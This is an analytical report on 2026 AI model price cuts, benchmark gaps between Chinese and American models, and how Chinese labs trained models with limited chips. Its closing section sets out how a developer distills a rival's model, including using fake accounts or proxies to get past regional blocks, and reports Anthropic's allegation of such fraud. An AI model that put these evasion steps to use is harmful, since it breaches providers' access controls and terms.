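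- Tencent cut the price of Hy-MT2-Pro, one of its own models, by nearly 70 per cent in the second week of June.
- MiniMax halved the price of its new M3.
- Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post, took 50 per cent off Qwen3.7-Max for the "618" sales, a midyear shopping festival.
- ByteDance introduced Seedance 2.0 Mini on 15 June. At 23 yuan ($3.40) per million tokens, this video model cost half as much as the standard Seedance 2.0. ByteDance also offered rebates to users of Coze, its platform for building agents.

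Not all of these were lasting price cuts. Alibaba tied its cut to a sales event, and ByteDance sold a cheaper model alongside the standard one.

Jiang quoted analysts at Bank of America Securities who saw only limited differences in ability between the main Chinese models. Customers therefore lose little by switching to a cheaper model, so it is hard for any company to charge much more than the others. Running costs were also falling, so analysts expected further price cuts.

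Some Chinese companies still charged more than before. Zhipu had raised its prices since February, and Moonshot priced K3's output at almost four times that of its predecessor. DeepSeek raised its prices on 16 August, five days before OpenAI cut the price of Sol. Price competition in China was strongest among models that customers could easily replace.

### Did Chinese competition cause the American cuts?

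No American company cited Chinese models as its reason for cutting prices. OpenAI credited lower running costs, and a person familiar with Anthropic told the Financial Times that Opus 5's price reflected how the company arranges its range of models and was unrelated to competitors. These statements are weak evidence because both companies were preparing to go public, and neither would have wanted to tell investors that cheaper rivals were forcing its prices down.

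Journalists were more willing to link the price cuts to Chinese competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) said that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. Liu (2026), in the Singapore newspaper The Business Times, made a stronger claim in the headline *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) described both Anthropic and Chinese models as growing competition.

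The timing seems at first to support the Chinese explanation. OpenAI made its first cuts two weeks after Moonshot released K3 and, by Axios' count, only three weeks after launching its own models. Price cuts more often come months after a launch. But the evidence differs considerably between the three models.

Luna's price cut is the strongest evidence of pressure from Chinese competitors. At maximum effort, Luna performed about as well as DeepSeek's V4 Flash in Artificial Analysis' tests and cost slightly less than twice as much, the Financial Times reported in mid-August. OpenAI had cut all of Luna's token prices by 80%, so at the old prices the same work would have cost almost ten times as much as with V4 Flash. Few companies would pay that for similar results unless they had reasons to avoid a Chinese model.

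IT之家 said OpenAI was responding to competition from V4 Flash and K3. The official V4 Flash can't have prompted OpenAI's cut because it came out a day later, but OpenAI would have known the price of the April preview.

OpenAI also faced American competition in low-priced models. Willison noted that Luna now cost less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose output cost $1.50 per million tokens, and that Luna's input price was a fifth of Anthropic's price for Claude Haiku 4.5. The cut led him to switch a demonstration website from the Google model to Luna.

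There is much less evidence that Terra's price cut was a response to Chinese competition. Terra was already slightly cheaper per token than K3. OpenAI may have wanted to widen that gap, but the cut was modest, saving only $11 on the job in the table.

Sol's closest competitor was Opus 5. Before the August cut, the two models cost the same for input, but Sol cost $30 for output and Opus 5 cost $25. Afterwards, Sol cost exactly 20 per cent less than Opus 5 for both. It still cost more than K3 and far more than V4 Pro. DeepSeek had also just raised its prices, which should have eased any pressure it put on Sol's price.

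OpenAI's July announcement fits this pattern. It compares Luna with Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, and reports that Luna scored higher, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99 per cent lower. The announcement doesn't mention any Chinese models. xAI's Grok 4.5 was another American competitor, but Axios and Reuters both singled out Anthropic.

### Complaints about bills came first

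On 15 June, a month before Moonshot released K3, Caixin's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) ("AI giants see a 'wave of price cuts'") reported that large companies and start-ups were already unhappy about fast-rising AI costs. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering large cuts in its token prices, partly because it expected Anthropic to make similar ones.

Two changes had pushed bills up. Axios noted that newer reasoning models used far more tokens on long agent tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic had also moved some business customers from fixed subscriptions to usage-based pricing, so those customers now paid for each additional token. Some companies responded by capping how much AI their staff could use.

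These complaints don't rule out Chinese influence, because customers have more leverage when they can switch to a cheaper model. According to Caixin, the dissatisfied companies were increasingly turning to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. DoorDash and the home-rental company Airbnb told the Financial Times that they had started using Chinese models to control spending. But the pressure from Chinese models had built up over months, and K3 was at most one part of it.

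### How far lower running costs explain the cuts

On 29 July, the day before the first cuts, OpenAI described how it had used Sol to make GPT-5.6 cheaper to run. Sol rewrote the kernels, the programs that do the model's arithmetic on the chips, so that work the chips had been repeating could be done in advance, avoided or run in parallel. This and related improvements cut the total cost of serving the model by 20 per cent.

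Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments on generating tokens faster, which raised efficiency by more than 15 per cent. If the two gains are separate, the cost per token falls to 0.8 / 1.15, or about 70 per cent of what it was. The table compares a saving of that size with the actual price cuts for the job of 10 million input and 2 million output tokens.

| Model | Old bill | Bill if prices fell with costs | Actual new bill |
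|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | $22.00 | $15.30 | $4.40 |
| Terra | $55.00 | $38.26 | $44.00 |
| Sol | $110.00 | $76.52 | $80.00 |

The savings cover the price cuts for Terra and Sol, but not for Luna. Either OpenAI had other savings on Luna, or it had been making a large profit on each token and gave up most of it. The estimate of the savings is generous, since the two gains may overlap and OpenAI may not have achieved both on all three models.

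Costs had been falling for years. The newsletter Latent Space argues that a given level of ability keeps getting much cheaper, even after developers have made the easiest improvements. An 80 per cent price cut would be less surprising if OpenAI had accumulated several improvements and passed on the savings all at once.

OpenAI could afford to cut prices because its costs fell, but that doesn't explain why it chose to. A company without competitors could keep the savings as profit, and would lower its prices only if it expected customers to buy enough additional tokens to make up for the lower price.

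OpenAI seems to have expected some of that. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the new prices "expand the range of work that becomes practical", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra*. IT之家 compared this reasoning to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that more efficient coal engines led Britain to burn more coal.

OpenAI would have to sell five times as many Luna tokens and 1.25 times as many Terra tokens to bring in as much money as before. For Sol, it would have to sell 1.4 times as many tokens, assuming the same mix as in the job above. IT之家 doubted that the price cuts would pay off soon, because OpenAI was losing money and had committed about $600 billion to computing by 2030. Newer chips may help by processing many more tokens for the same electricity.

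Falling costs let the companies afford the cuts, and complaints about bills gave them a reason to make them. Chinese models probably made the cut to Luna's price larger. Even without those models, OpenAI would very likely have cut Sol's price in response to Opus 5.

### The prices that didn't fall

The best models stayed expensive. On 30 July, OpenAI left Sol at $5 and $30, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 at $10 and $50 that summer. Mantas Lukauskas, who leads AI technology at the web-hosting company Hostinger, told the Financial Times that prices for the best models were steady or rising. Lukauskas thought American developers had cut the prices of their mid-range models while trying to protect those of their most advanced ones.

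In July OpenAI also introduced Fast mode for Sol, which runs the model up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, or $10 and $60 at the rates of the time. Fast mode replaced an earlier priority service, and customers could still use Sol at the normal speed and price. IT之家 nevertheless called the change a price increase for OpenAI's top model.

In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more powerful model than Sol, for $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same price as Fable 5. The job in the table would cost $200 with Astra, compared with $110 for Sol at its original price. OpenAI argued that Astra finishes tasks with fewer tokens and fewer failed attempts, which would narrow the gap. Astra would have to use 45 per cent fewer tokens than Sol to bring the cost down to $110.

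### The end of the Sol discount

OpenAI had promised the discount "at least through November 21", and its pricing page, *Flagship models*, later listed 30 November as the last day. It is unclear whether Sol went back to $5 and $30 in December.

OpenAI announced the three-month discount in a forum post, *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026). One developer asked what would happen when it ended. Another expected the old price to return, but pointed out that OpenAI might have a new model by November. OpenAI released one within five weeks, and by then the answer mattered little to most customers.

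*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 22 September that GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, half the discounted price of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored better on benchmarks. A customer who had paid $110 for the job in July could now use a better model and pay $40. VentureBeat, which published the article, described the new price as "Sonnet-class", and the output price matches Sonnet 5's. This is another sign that OpenAI was setting its prices with Anthropic in mind.

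GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. The output price was about a twelfth of GPT-5.6 Luna's in June. OpenAI again attributed the cut to more efficient computing and better reuse of stored input.

### Prices at the start of December

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026). The new Astra costs 20 per cent less than the old one for new input and output, and 60 per cent less for stored input. The agent task described above, which is mostly stored input, costs $1.76 instead of $2.65, about a third less.

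The table compares OpenAI's range with some recent Chinese models, using the latest prices given for each.

| Model | Input | Output | Bill for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | $160.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | $40.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | 1.50 | 4.50 | $24.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 1.00 | 5.00 | $20.00 |
| MiniMax M4 | 0.80 | 3.10 | $14.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | 0.30 | 1.20 | $5.40 |
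| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 | $2.70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | $2.00 |

The cheapest model in the table is American. In July, the same job would have cost $22 with Luna before the cut and about $2 with V4 Flash. DeepSeek still charges less than OpenAI for stored input, so it can remain cheaper for agents, and V4.1 Flash may be more capable than Luna. But American models are no longer necessarily expensive for simple, high-volume work such as sorting messages or summarising documents.

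OpenAI's best model now costs more than its best model did in the summer. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 45 per cent more for this job than GPT-5.6 Sol did at launch, although it is also much more capable.

OpenAI takes 30 per cent off some background requests if customers allow it two hours to finish them, and 40 per cent off if they allow eight. Its faster Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the job would cost $24 with an eight-hour wait and $120 with Ultrafast before March.

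## How near the Chinese models came to the best American ones

At the end of August 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were three points behind the best American model on the Intelligence Index, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was ten points behind. Estimates of how far the Chinese models lagged in time ranged from a few weeks to eight months, depending on the tests. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was also three points behind the leader when it came out in October. By early December it was 18 points behind, mostly because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index, and partly because American companies had released better models.

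### The scores side by side

The table compares models on two versions of the Index. Most of the American scores for August come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and those for September come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3.

| Model | Version 4.1.1, late August | Version 4.3, September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
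| Grok 4.6 | 61 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | about 44 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 | – |

Only a few American companies were ahead of the Chinese firms. In July, K3 ranked above every model from Meta, xAI and Google, and Artificial Analysis noted that the top three models came from three different developers. The gap journalists wrote about was between the Chinese models and those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

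Differences of a point or two mean little. Opus 5 scored 61 when Anthropic released it in July, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That put it four points ahead of K3. A month later it led by three, although neither model had changed.

### Why 53 out of 63 doesn't mean 84 per cent

V4 Pro's score was 84 per cent of Opus 5's, but only 71 per cent on the harder tests of September. On those tests it also fell from one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna to two points behind. The scores depend heavily on how hard the tests are, and the ratio between two scores would measure relative ability only if zero meant no ability and every point represented the same amount of ability.

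A simple model from the theory of testing shows why. Suppose a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

If one model solves 63 per cent of a set of equally hard tasks and another solves 53 per cent, their abilities differ by ln(63/37) − ln(53/47), or about 0.41. In the table, that difference stays fixed and only the difficulty of the tasks changes.

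| Tasks | Stronger model solves | Weaker model solves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 85.6% | 95% |
| Medium | 63% | 53% | 84% |
| Hard | 10% | 6.9% | 69% |

The two models look similar on easy tasks and far apart on hard ones, so anyone comparing them can make the gap look smaller or larger by choosing the tasks. The gap also looks different when measured by failures instead of successes. On the medium tasks the weaker model fails 47 times in 100 and the stronger one 37 times, so a user would have to fix 27 per cent more mistakes with the weaker model.

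Percentages in the press have the same weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence, the news agency's research arm, put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). These figures probably come from LiveBench, a public ranking of language models that the analysts cited. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

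A series like this can show a trend if the tests stay the same, but it is much less informative about the size of the gap. On the Intelligence Index, K3 was 5 per cent behind Opus 5 in August and 14 per cent behind in September.

A Bloomberg analysis published in August found that the American lead was narrowing and Chinese companies were releasing advanced models faster, but that the top American systems still did better on benchmarks, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026). Chinese developers were winning customers around the world mainly on price.

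### The gap in blind votes

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, gave the spring's most quoted figure, which was smaller still. It put Anthropic's best model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March and described the gap as basically closed. 吕, who relayed the figure, warned that this did not mean the two countries were level in everything.

The percentage probably comes from Arena ratings, which Stanford used for the same comparison a year earlier. A lead of 2.7 per cent at around 1,500 points is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. The percentage itself is meaningless because only the difference between two Arena ratings matters.

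By late August the gap was about 19 points. In the rankings that 凤凰网 reproduced, K3 came tenth on the overall board with 1,489 points and Claude Fable 5 came first with 1,508, so K3 would win about 47 per cent of votes against it. K3 did better on the other two boards:

- On the code board it was sixth, 10 points behind the leader and ahead of Opus 5.
- On the front-end board it was third, and voters would prefer its work to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time.

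The votes also rank American models differently from the Index. Opus 5, which led the Index, was seventh on the overall board, three points above K3, a lead well within the margin of error. Two older Opus models ranked above it, and no OpenAI model made the top ten. Arena's visitors seem to reward qualities that the Index doesn't test, such as style and clarity.

### How many months behind?

A delay in months is easier to understand than a gap in points. In *Prediction*, Dborin explains the usual method for open and closed models, which is to take the best open model's score and count the time back to when the best closed model first reached it. The same method works for Chinese and American models.

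Several such estimates use different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the April preview of V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas, Digital Today reported. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the Intelligence Index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a result from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October to track models over time.

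| Source | Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | V4 Pro preview and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | V4 Pro preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an earlier American model | 93 days |

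One of the two estimates of how far the V4 Pro preview trailed the best American models is almost four times the other. CAISI found it about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, while on the Intelligence Index it matched a model from February. The choice of tests explains most of the difference. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in showing that America leads, but CAISI also ranked V4 Pro as the best Chinese model of the time.

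A small change in score can also change the measured delay by months. K3 scored 57 points in July, above Claude Opus 4.8's 56, so the first American model to match it was Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3 came out. If K3 had scored two points lower, it would have matched an older model and the delay would have been longer.

A gap in points doesn't convert neatly into months either. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in 2026. It estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its scale since late 2024. At that rate 8 points would take about seven months, but the measured delay was four months. The best models may have improved unusually fast in early 2026, which would make the gap look large in points and small in months.

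All these delays are measured on the day a model comes out. If a Chinese developer matched an American model after three months and then released nothing for six, its delay would grow from three months to nine before the next release, averaging six. A customer who always uses the best Chinese model is therefore further behind, on average, than the release-day figures show.

American companies can also take months to catch up. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach Fable 5's level on the Progress Index, nearly twice as long as K3.1 Pro took.

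### Do the benchmarks flatter the Chinese models?

Developers can download the questions in most public benchmarks. A company can train a model on similar tasks, and sometimes the questions themselves end up in the training data. Either can raise a model's score more than its ability. American companies can do this too, so the criticism needs evidence that Chinese models benefit more.

On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers in its Index to 40 per cent, to prevent gaming. It raised the share to 45 per cent in version 4.3. Over those revisions, K3's gap to Opus 5 grew from three points to about seven, and V4 Pro's from ten to fifteen. This is some evidence of gaming, but Artificial Analysis also made the tests harder at the same time, which can widen a gap even without gaming.

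The Chinese models also trailed by more on hard tests from elsewhere. In November SemiAnalysis, a research firm, released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 expert tasks in fields such as chip design, law and materials science. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The top six models were all American and the sixth scored 10.1 per cent, so the best Chinese model scored at most about half as high as Astra. In computer security, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the newest leading models.

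Developers' own comparisons are more flattering. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on most of Moonshot's tests but ranked below it on the Index.

Alibaba's small Qwen3.8-27B raises a similar doubt about the index. It scored 52 in August, one point less than V4 Pro, which has about 60 times as many parameters. Willison called it "a truly astonishing model", and it may be. But a model that small can't store nearly as much knowledge as V4 Pro, so the index probably doesn't measure some benefit of size.

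The Chinese models did better on other private tests, whose questions their makers could not have trained on. In July K3 came second on AA-Briefcase, which gives agents realistic office projects with thousands of files and whose tasks are all secret. Artificial Analysis rated K3 at 1,543, only 31 points below Fable 5, but found that K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. In September GLM-5.3 scored 62.2 per cent on a private test of business software, against 68.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

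Blind votes are also hard to game this way, because visitors write their own requests. But a developer can still train a model to give the kind of answer voters like, and the votes rarely cover tasks that take hours.

Users' reports are weaker evidence. After K3.1 Pro came out, developers on X praised its 3D websites, according to 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！* ("Kimi K3.1 Pro breaks into the global top four"). But Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the launch also brought allegations of paid influencers. Kan and colleagues, writing about praise for a Google model, argue that enthusiasm online mostly reflects how pleasant a model is to work with, since few of the people posting give it problems hard enough to reach its limits. The same point applies to Chinese models.

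### Kimi K3.1 Pro reaches fourth place

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. The model is the same size as K3. Moonshot trained it further, with much more computing power for reinforcement learning, and its score on the Index rose by 11 points.

Artificial Analysis scores Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 on version 4.3.2 of its evaluation, fourth among all models (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In the South Korean newspaper ETNews, 박 (2026) concluded that Chinese companies were right behind the Americans (*중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). The article also reported that an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had come second on a computer security index, solving 57 per cent of the tasks.

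The average task cost about a third less with K3.1 Pro than with GPT-6 Astra, at $2.11 against $3.26 for Astra on a slightly earlier version of the Index. 新智元 wrote that K3.1 Pro cost a fifth as much as Astra, which is true of the token prices. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

K3.1 Pro held its high rank for four days, until Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October. The new version gives private tests 60 per cent of the weight. K3.1 Pro had been ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but in version 5 it scored 46 to GPT-6 Astra's 57. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

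The table shows how much each test contributed to K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit against Opus 5.5. The last column is the difference in scores multiplied by the test's weight. K3.1 Pro's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* ("Intelligence Index v5 goes online").

| Test | Private? | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
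| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks on a command line) | No, but new | 34% | 59% | 3.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | Yes | 25.5% | 46% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | No | 37% | 68% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (research physics) | Yes | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |
| The other five tests | Three of them | – | – | about 0.5 |

K3.1 Pro's results are more mixed than they would be if training on known tests were the main explanation. In that case, it should have done well on the public tests and badly on the private ones. It nearly kept up with Opus 5.5 overall on the other five tests, which carry half the weight, most of it on private tests. It did very badly on HLE-Diamond, whose questions come from an exam that has been public for years.

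The coding results fit the suspicion better. K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test, with 67 per cent, whereas K3 had scored 13 per cent three months earlier. But K3.1 Pro scored little more than half as much as Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode 2.0, a test released after K3.1 Pro. Moonshot may have trained the model heavily on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

Another difference is that a Terminal-Bench solution has to work, while a FrontierCode solution has to be a change that the program's maintainers would accept. Working code can still be rejected because, as 杨 explains, maintainers also care whether a change is limited to what is necessary, whether it matches the existing style and whether it could break something else.

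The older versions of the Index therefore probably overrated the Chinese models, but more because they gave little weight to scientific work and careful programming than because they used questions the models had seen before. The older scores may be the better guide for a company that needs neither kind of work.

### The gap in December

American companies released several stronger models in the next few weeks. Google introduced Gemini 4 Carbon on 27 October, and it took first place on version 5 the next day, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 and took first place (Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

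祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both had 62 points in early December, while K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. K3.1 Pro was still the highest-ranked Chinese model, but its gap to the leader had grown by 15 points since October. The switch to version 5 accounts for nine of those points and the new American models for about six.

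Google's position changed the most. In early September, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot and Zhipu above Google. Three months later, Google was level with OpenAI and 15 points ahead of Moonshot.

Dborin had predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December. MiniMax released M4 that day, but no Chinese model was in the top ten when 祁 wrote three days later.

Fable 5.2, the top-scoring model, costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task, so few customers would use it for routine work. Cheaper American models were also ahead of the Chinese ones. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on version 5 in October, nine points more than K3.1 Pro, and cost $1.27 per task. K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on the previous version.

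Rankings also cover only the models that companies let others test. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Anthropic has similarly used an internal model for research. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, so outsiders cannot measure the full gap, but it is probably wider than the public scores indicate.

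Part of the December gap may be due to timing, since K3.1 Pro was six weeks old and its American rivals were newer. 祁 suspects a more lasting cause: American companies increasingly use their own models to develop the next ones, and are making it harder for others to learn from those models' outputs. The next Chinese releases may not come soon enough to show which explanation is right. EconoTimes reported in late November that American limits on advanced computing could delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

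## How the firms released models so quickly with fewer advanced chips

Chinese firms released models quickly in 2026 mainly because they retrained their existing models and chose designs that need little computation for their size. Some of them probably also learned from American models without permission, which may have saved them time but can't explain most of the progress. The shortage of advanced chips still held them back, most visibly when they had to serve many customers.

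### What the export controls block

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. Japan and the Netherlands have since tightened their own rules. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that the Dutch company ASML limits sales to China of its best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and that Nvidia, AMD and Intel can't sell their most advanced chips there. The controls on machines make it hard for Chinese factories to produce equivalent chips, so the controls on chips are harder to escape.

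China caused some of the shortage itself. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, worth over $50 billion, DW reported around the start of the year. But Chinese customs officials had reportedly told companies not to buy them, while the leadership wanted the country to make its own chips. The Trump administration had allowed sales of some less powerful chips to China, but an American official told lawmakers in July that very few had gone there, according to The Washington Post.

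American companies also invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group. BOFIT reported a similar gap in August 2026, although Chinese spending was growing fast. Alibaba's investments rose from 86 billion to 126 billion yuan (about $19 billion) in the year to March, and Tencent's nearly tripled to 53 billion yuan in the second quarter.

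Part of that money went on higher prices. China's imports of integrated circuits and similar parts rose 58 per cent in value in the first seven months of 2026, but the number of integrated circuits rose about 8 per cent. The average price therefore rose roughly 46 per cent (1.58 / 1.08), partly because memory chips became much more expensive.

### Retraining an existing model

The Japanese business daily Nikkei surveyed five American and four Chinese developers and found that, since April, they had updated their high-performance models every 44 days on average. That is a third of the earlier interval, according to 财闻's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026) ("US and Chinese AI development cycle shortens to a third"). Since the average covers both countries, the main cause of the faster updates is probably common to both.

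The most likely explanation is post-training, which improves a finished base model. 姚宇航, a researcher, told 钛媒体 that developers had become much better at this and often no longer needed to train a new base model. At least three of the summer's ten releases (GLM-5.3, V4 Flash and Hy3) were updates of this kind, and V4 Pro probably was too.

Updating a model also takes less computation than training a new base model. MiniMax used a fifth as much computation for M4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training. If that ratio is typical, a company with a fixed number of chips could do five rounds of reinforcement learning in the time it takes to pre-train one base model.

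Post-training adds few new facts, as V4 Flash's unchanged score on obscure questions showed. A company that only retrains an existing base model will also eventually run out of easy improvements. MiniMax M3, LongCat-2.0 and Kimi K3 all needed new base models, so retraining better explains how often the firms released models than how they got close to the American models.

Another reason for the shorter cycle, according to Nikkei, is that AI now helps develop AI. For example, agents built many of GLM-5.3's practice tasks, and Tencent's Hy4 preview sped up the software that runs it. American companies probably gain more from this help, because their models are stronger and they have more chips to run them on.

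### Designs that need less computation

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. For LongCat-2.0, with 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, this gives about 10²⁵ operations. 王 reported that Meituan used 50,000 Chinese chips. If each of them sustained 100 trillion operations a second, an assumed figure, the calculation would take 23 days. A model of the same size that used all 1.6 trillion parameters for every token would take more than two years.

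The estimate leaves out attention, breakdowns and failed experiments, so training surely took longer. But the estimate shows why a mixture of experts suits a company with a limited supply of chips.

Chinese firms also save time by building on one another's published research. Zhipu and Meituan adopted DeepSeek's indexer for long texts, then found different ways to run it less often. Moonshot and Alibaba both replaced standard attention in 69 layers with tables of fixed size. A firm that adopts a published method avoids many of the failed experiments behind it, though it still has to train its own model.

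Published research helps explain why so many Chinese companies reached a similar level within months. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Business Standard (2026) that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system" for making models close to the best in the world. Published research does less to explain how these companies caught up with American ones, which can read the same papers and usually publish less themselves.

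### Chinese chips and rented ones

Meituan is the clearest case of training without American hardware. It trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, with no Nvidia products, as Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, also points out. Public information about the chips behind the other nine models is much thinner:

- Zhipu served GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips during its anonymous trial, but that concerns running the model, which is easier than training it.
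- MiniMax measured the speed of its attention method on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that the United States banned a year later. MiniMax evidently still had access to some.

LongCat-2.0 therefore proves that a Chinese firm can train a very large model on domestic chips, but not that most Chinese firms do. It was also one of the weaker language models of the summer, though there is no way to tell whether its chips contributed to that.

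More money is going into domestic chips. On 21 July, Zhipu bought 中科加禾, which specialises in making different kinds of Chinese chips work together, 全天候科技 reported. In September, the chip designer Enflame raised 6.12 billion yuan in Shanghai, and its shares closed 188 per cent higher on the first day, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). But this investment doesn't give Chinese factories access to the machines that ASML isn't allowed to sell them.

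The firms may also have rented computing power abroad. Export controls mostly govern where a chip is shipped, so a Chinese company may be able to use restricted chips in a data centre in another country. MiniMax rents computing power from Alibaba Cloud, which has data centres inside and outside China. There is little public evidence that any of the ten models was trained abroad, so it is hard to say how much renting abroad helped.

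### How distillation works

DeepSeek distilled its own specialist models into V4, which needs no one's permission. The dispute with the United States is about distilling another company's model. That takes roughly four steps:

1. The developer writes a large number of requests for a skill it wants to improve, such as fixing software or using a search tool.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. If the teacher's owner blocks the developer's country, the developer needs accounts under other names or a proxy, a service that passes requests on and hides where they come from.
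3. It throws out bad answers. For programming, it can run the code and keep only what works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to make the saved answers more probable.

In the last step, training lowers the sum of −ln p over all the tokens in the saved answers, where p is the probability the student assigns to each token. A token with a probability of 5 per cent adds 3.0 to the sum, but only 0.7 once training has raised its probability to 50 per cent.

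This is cruder than what DeepSeek did with its own models, because an outsider normally sees only the token the teacher produced, not the probabilities of all the alternatives. The outsider can still prompt the teacher for step-by-step reasoning, or have it grade the student's answers and use the grades in reinforcement learning.

### What Anthropic and Washington alleged

On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model, in breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. None of the three had responded to TechInformed when it published its article.

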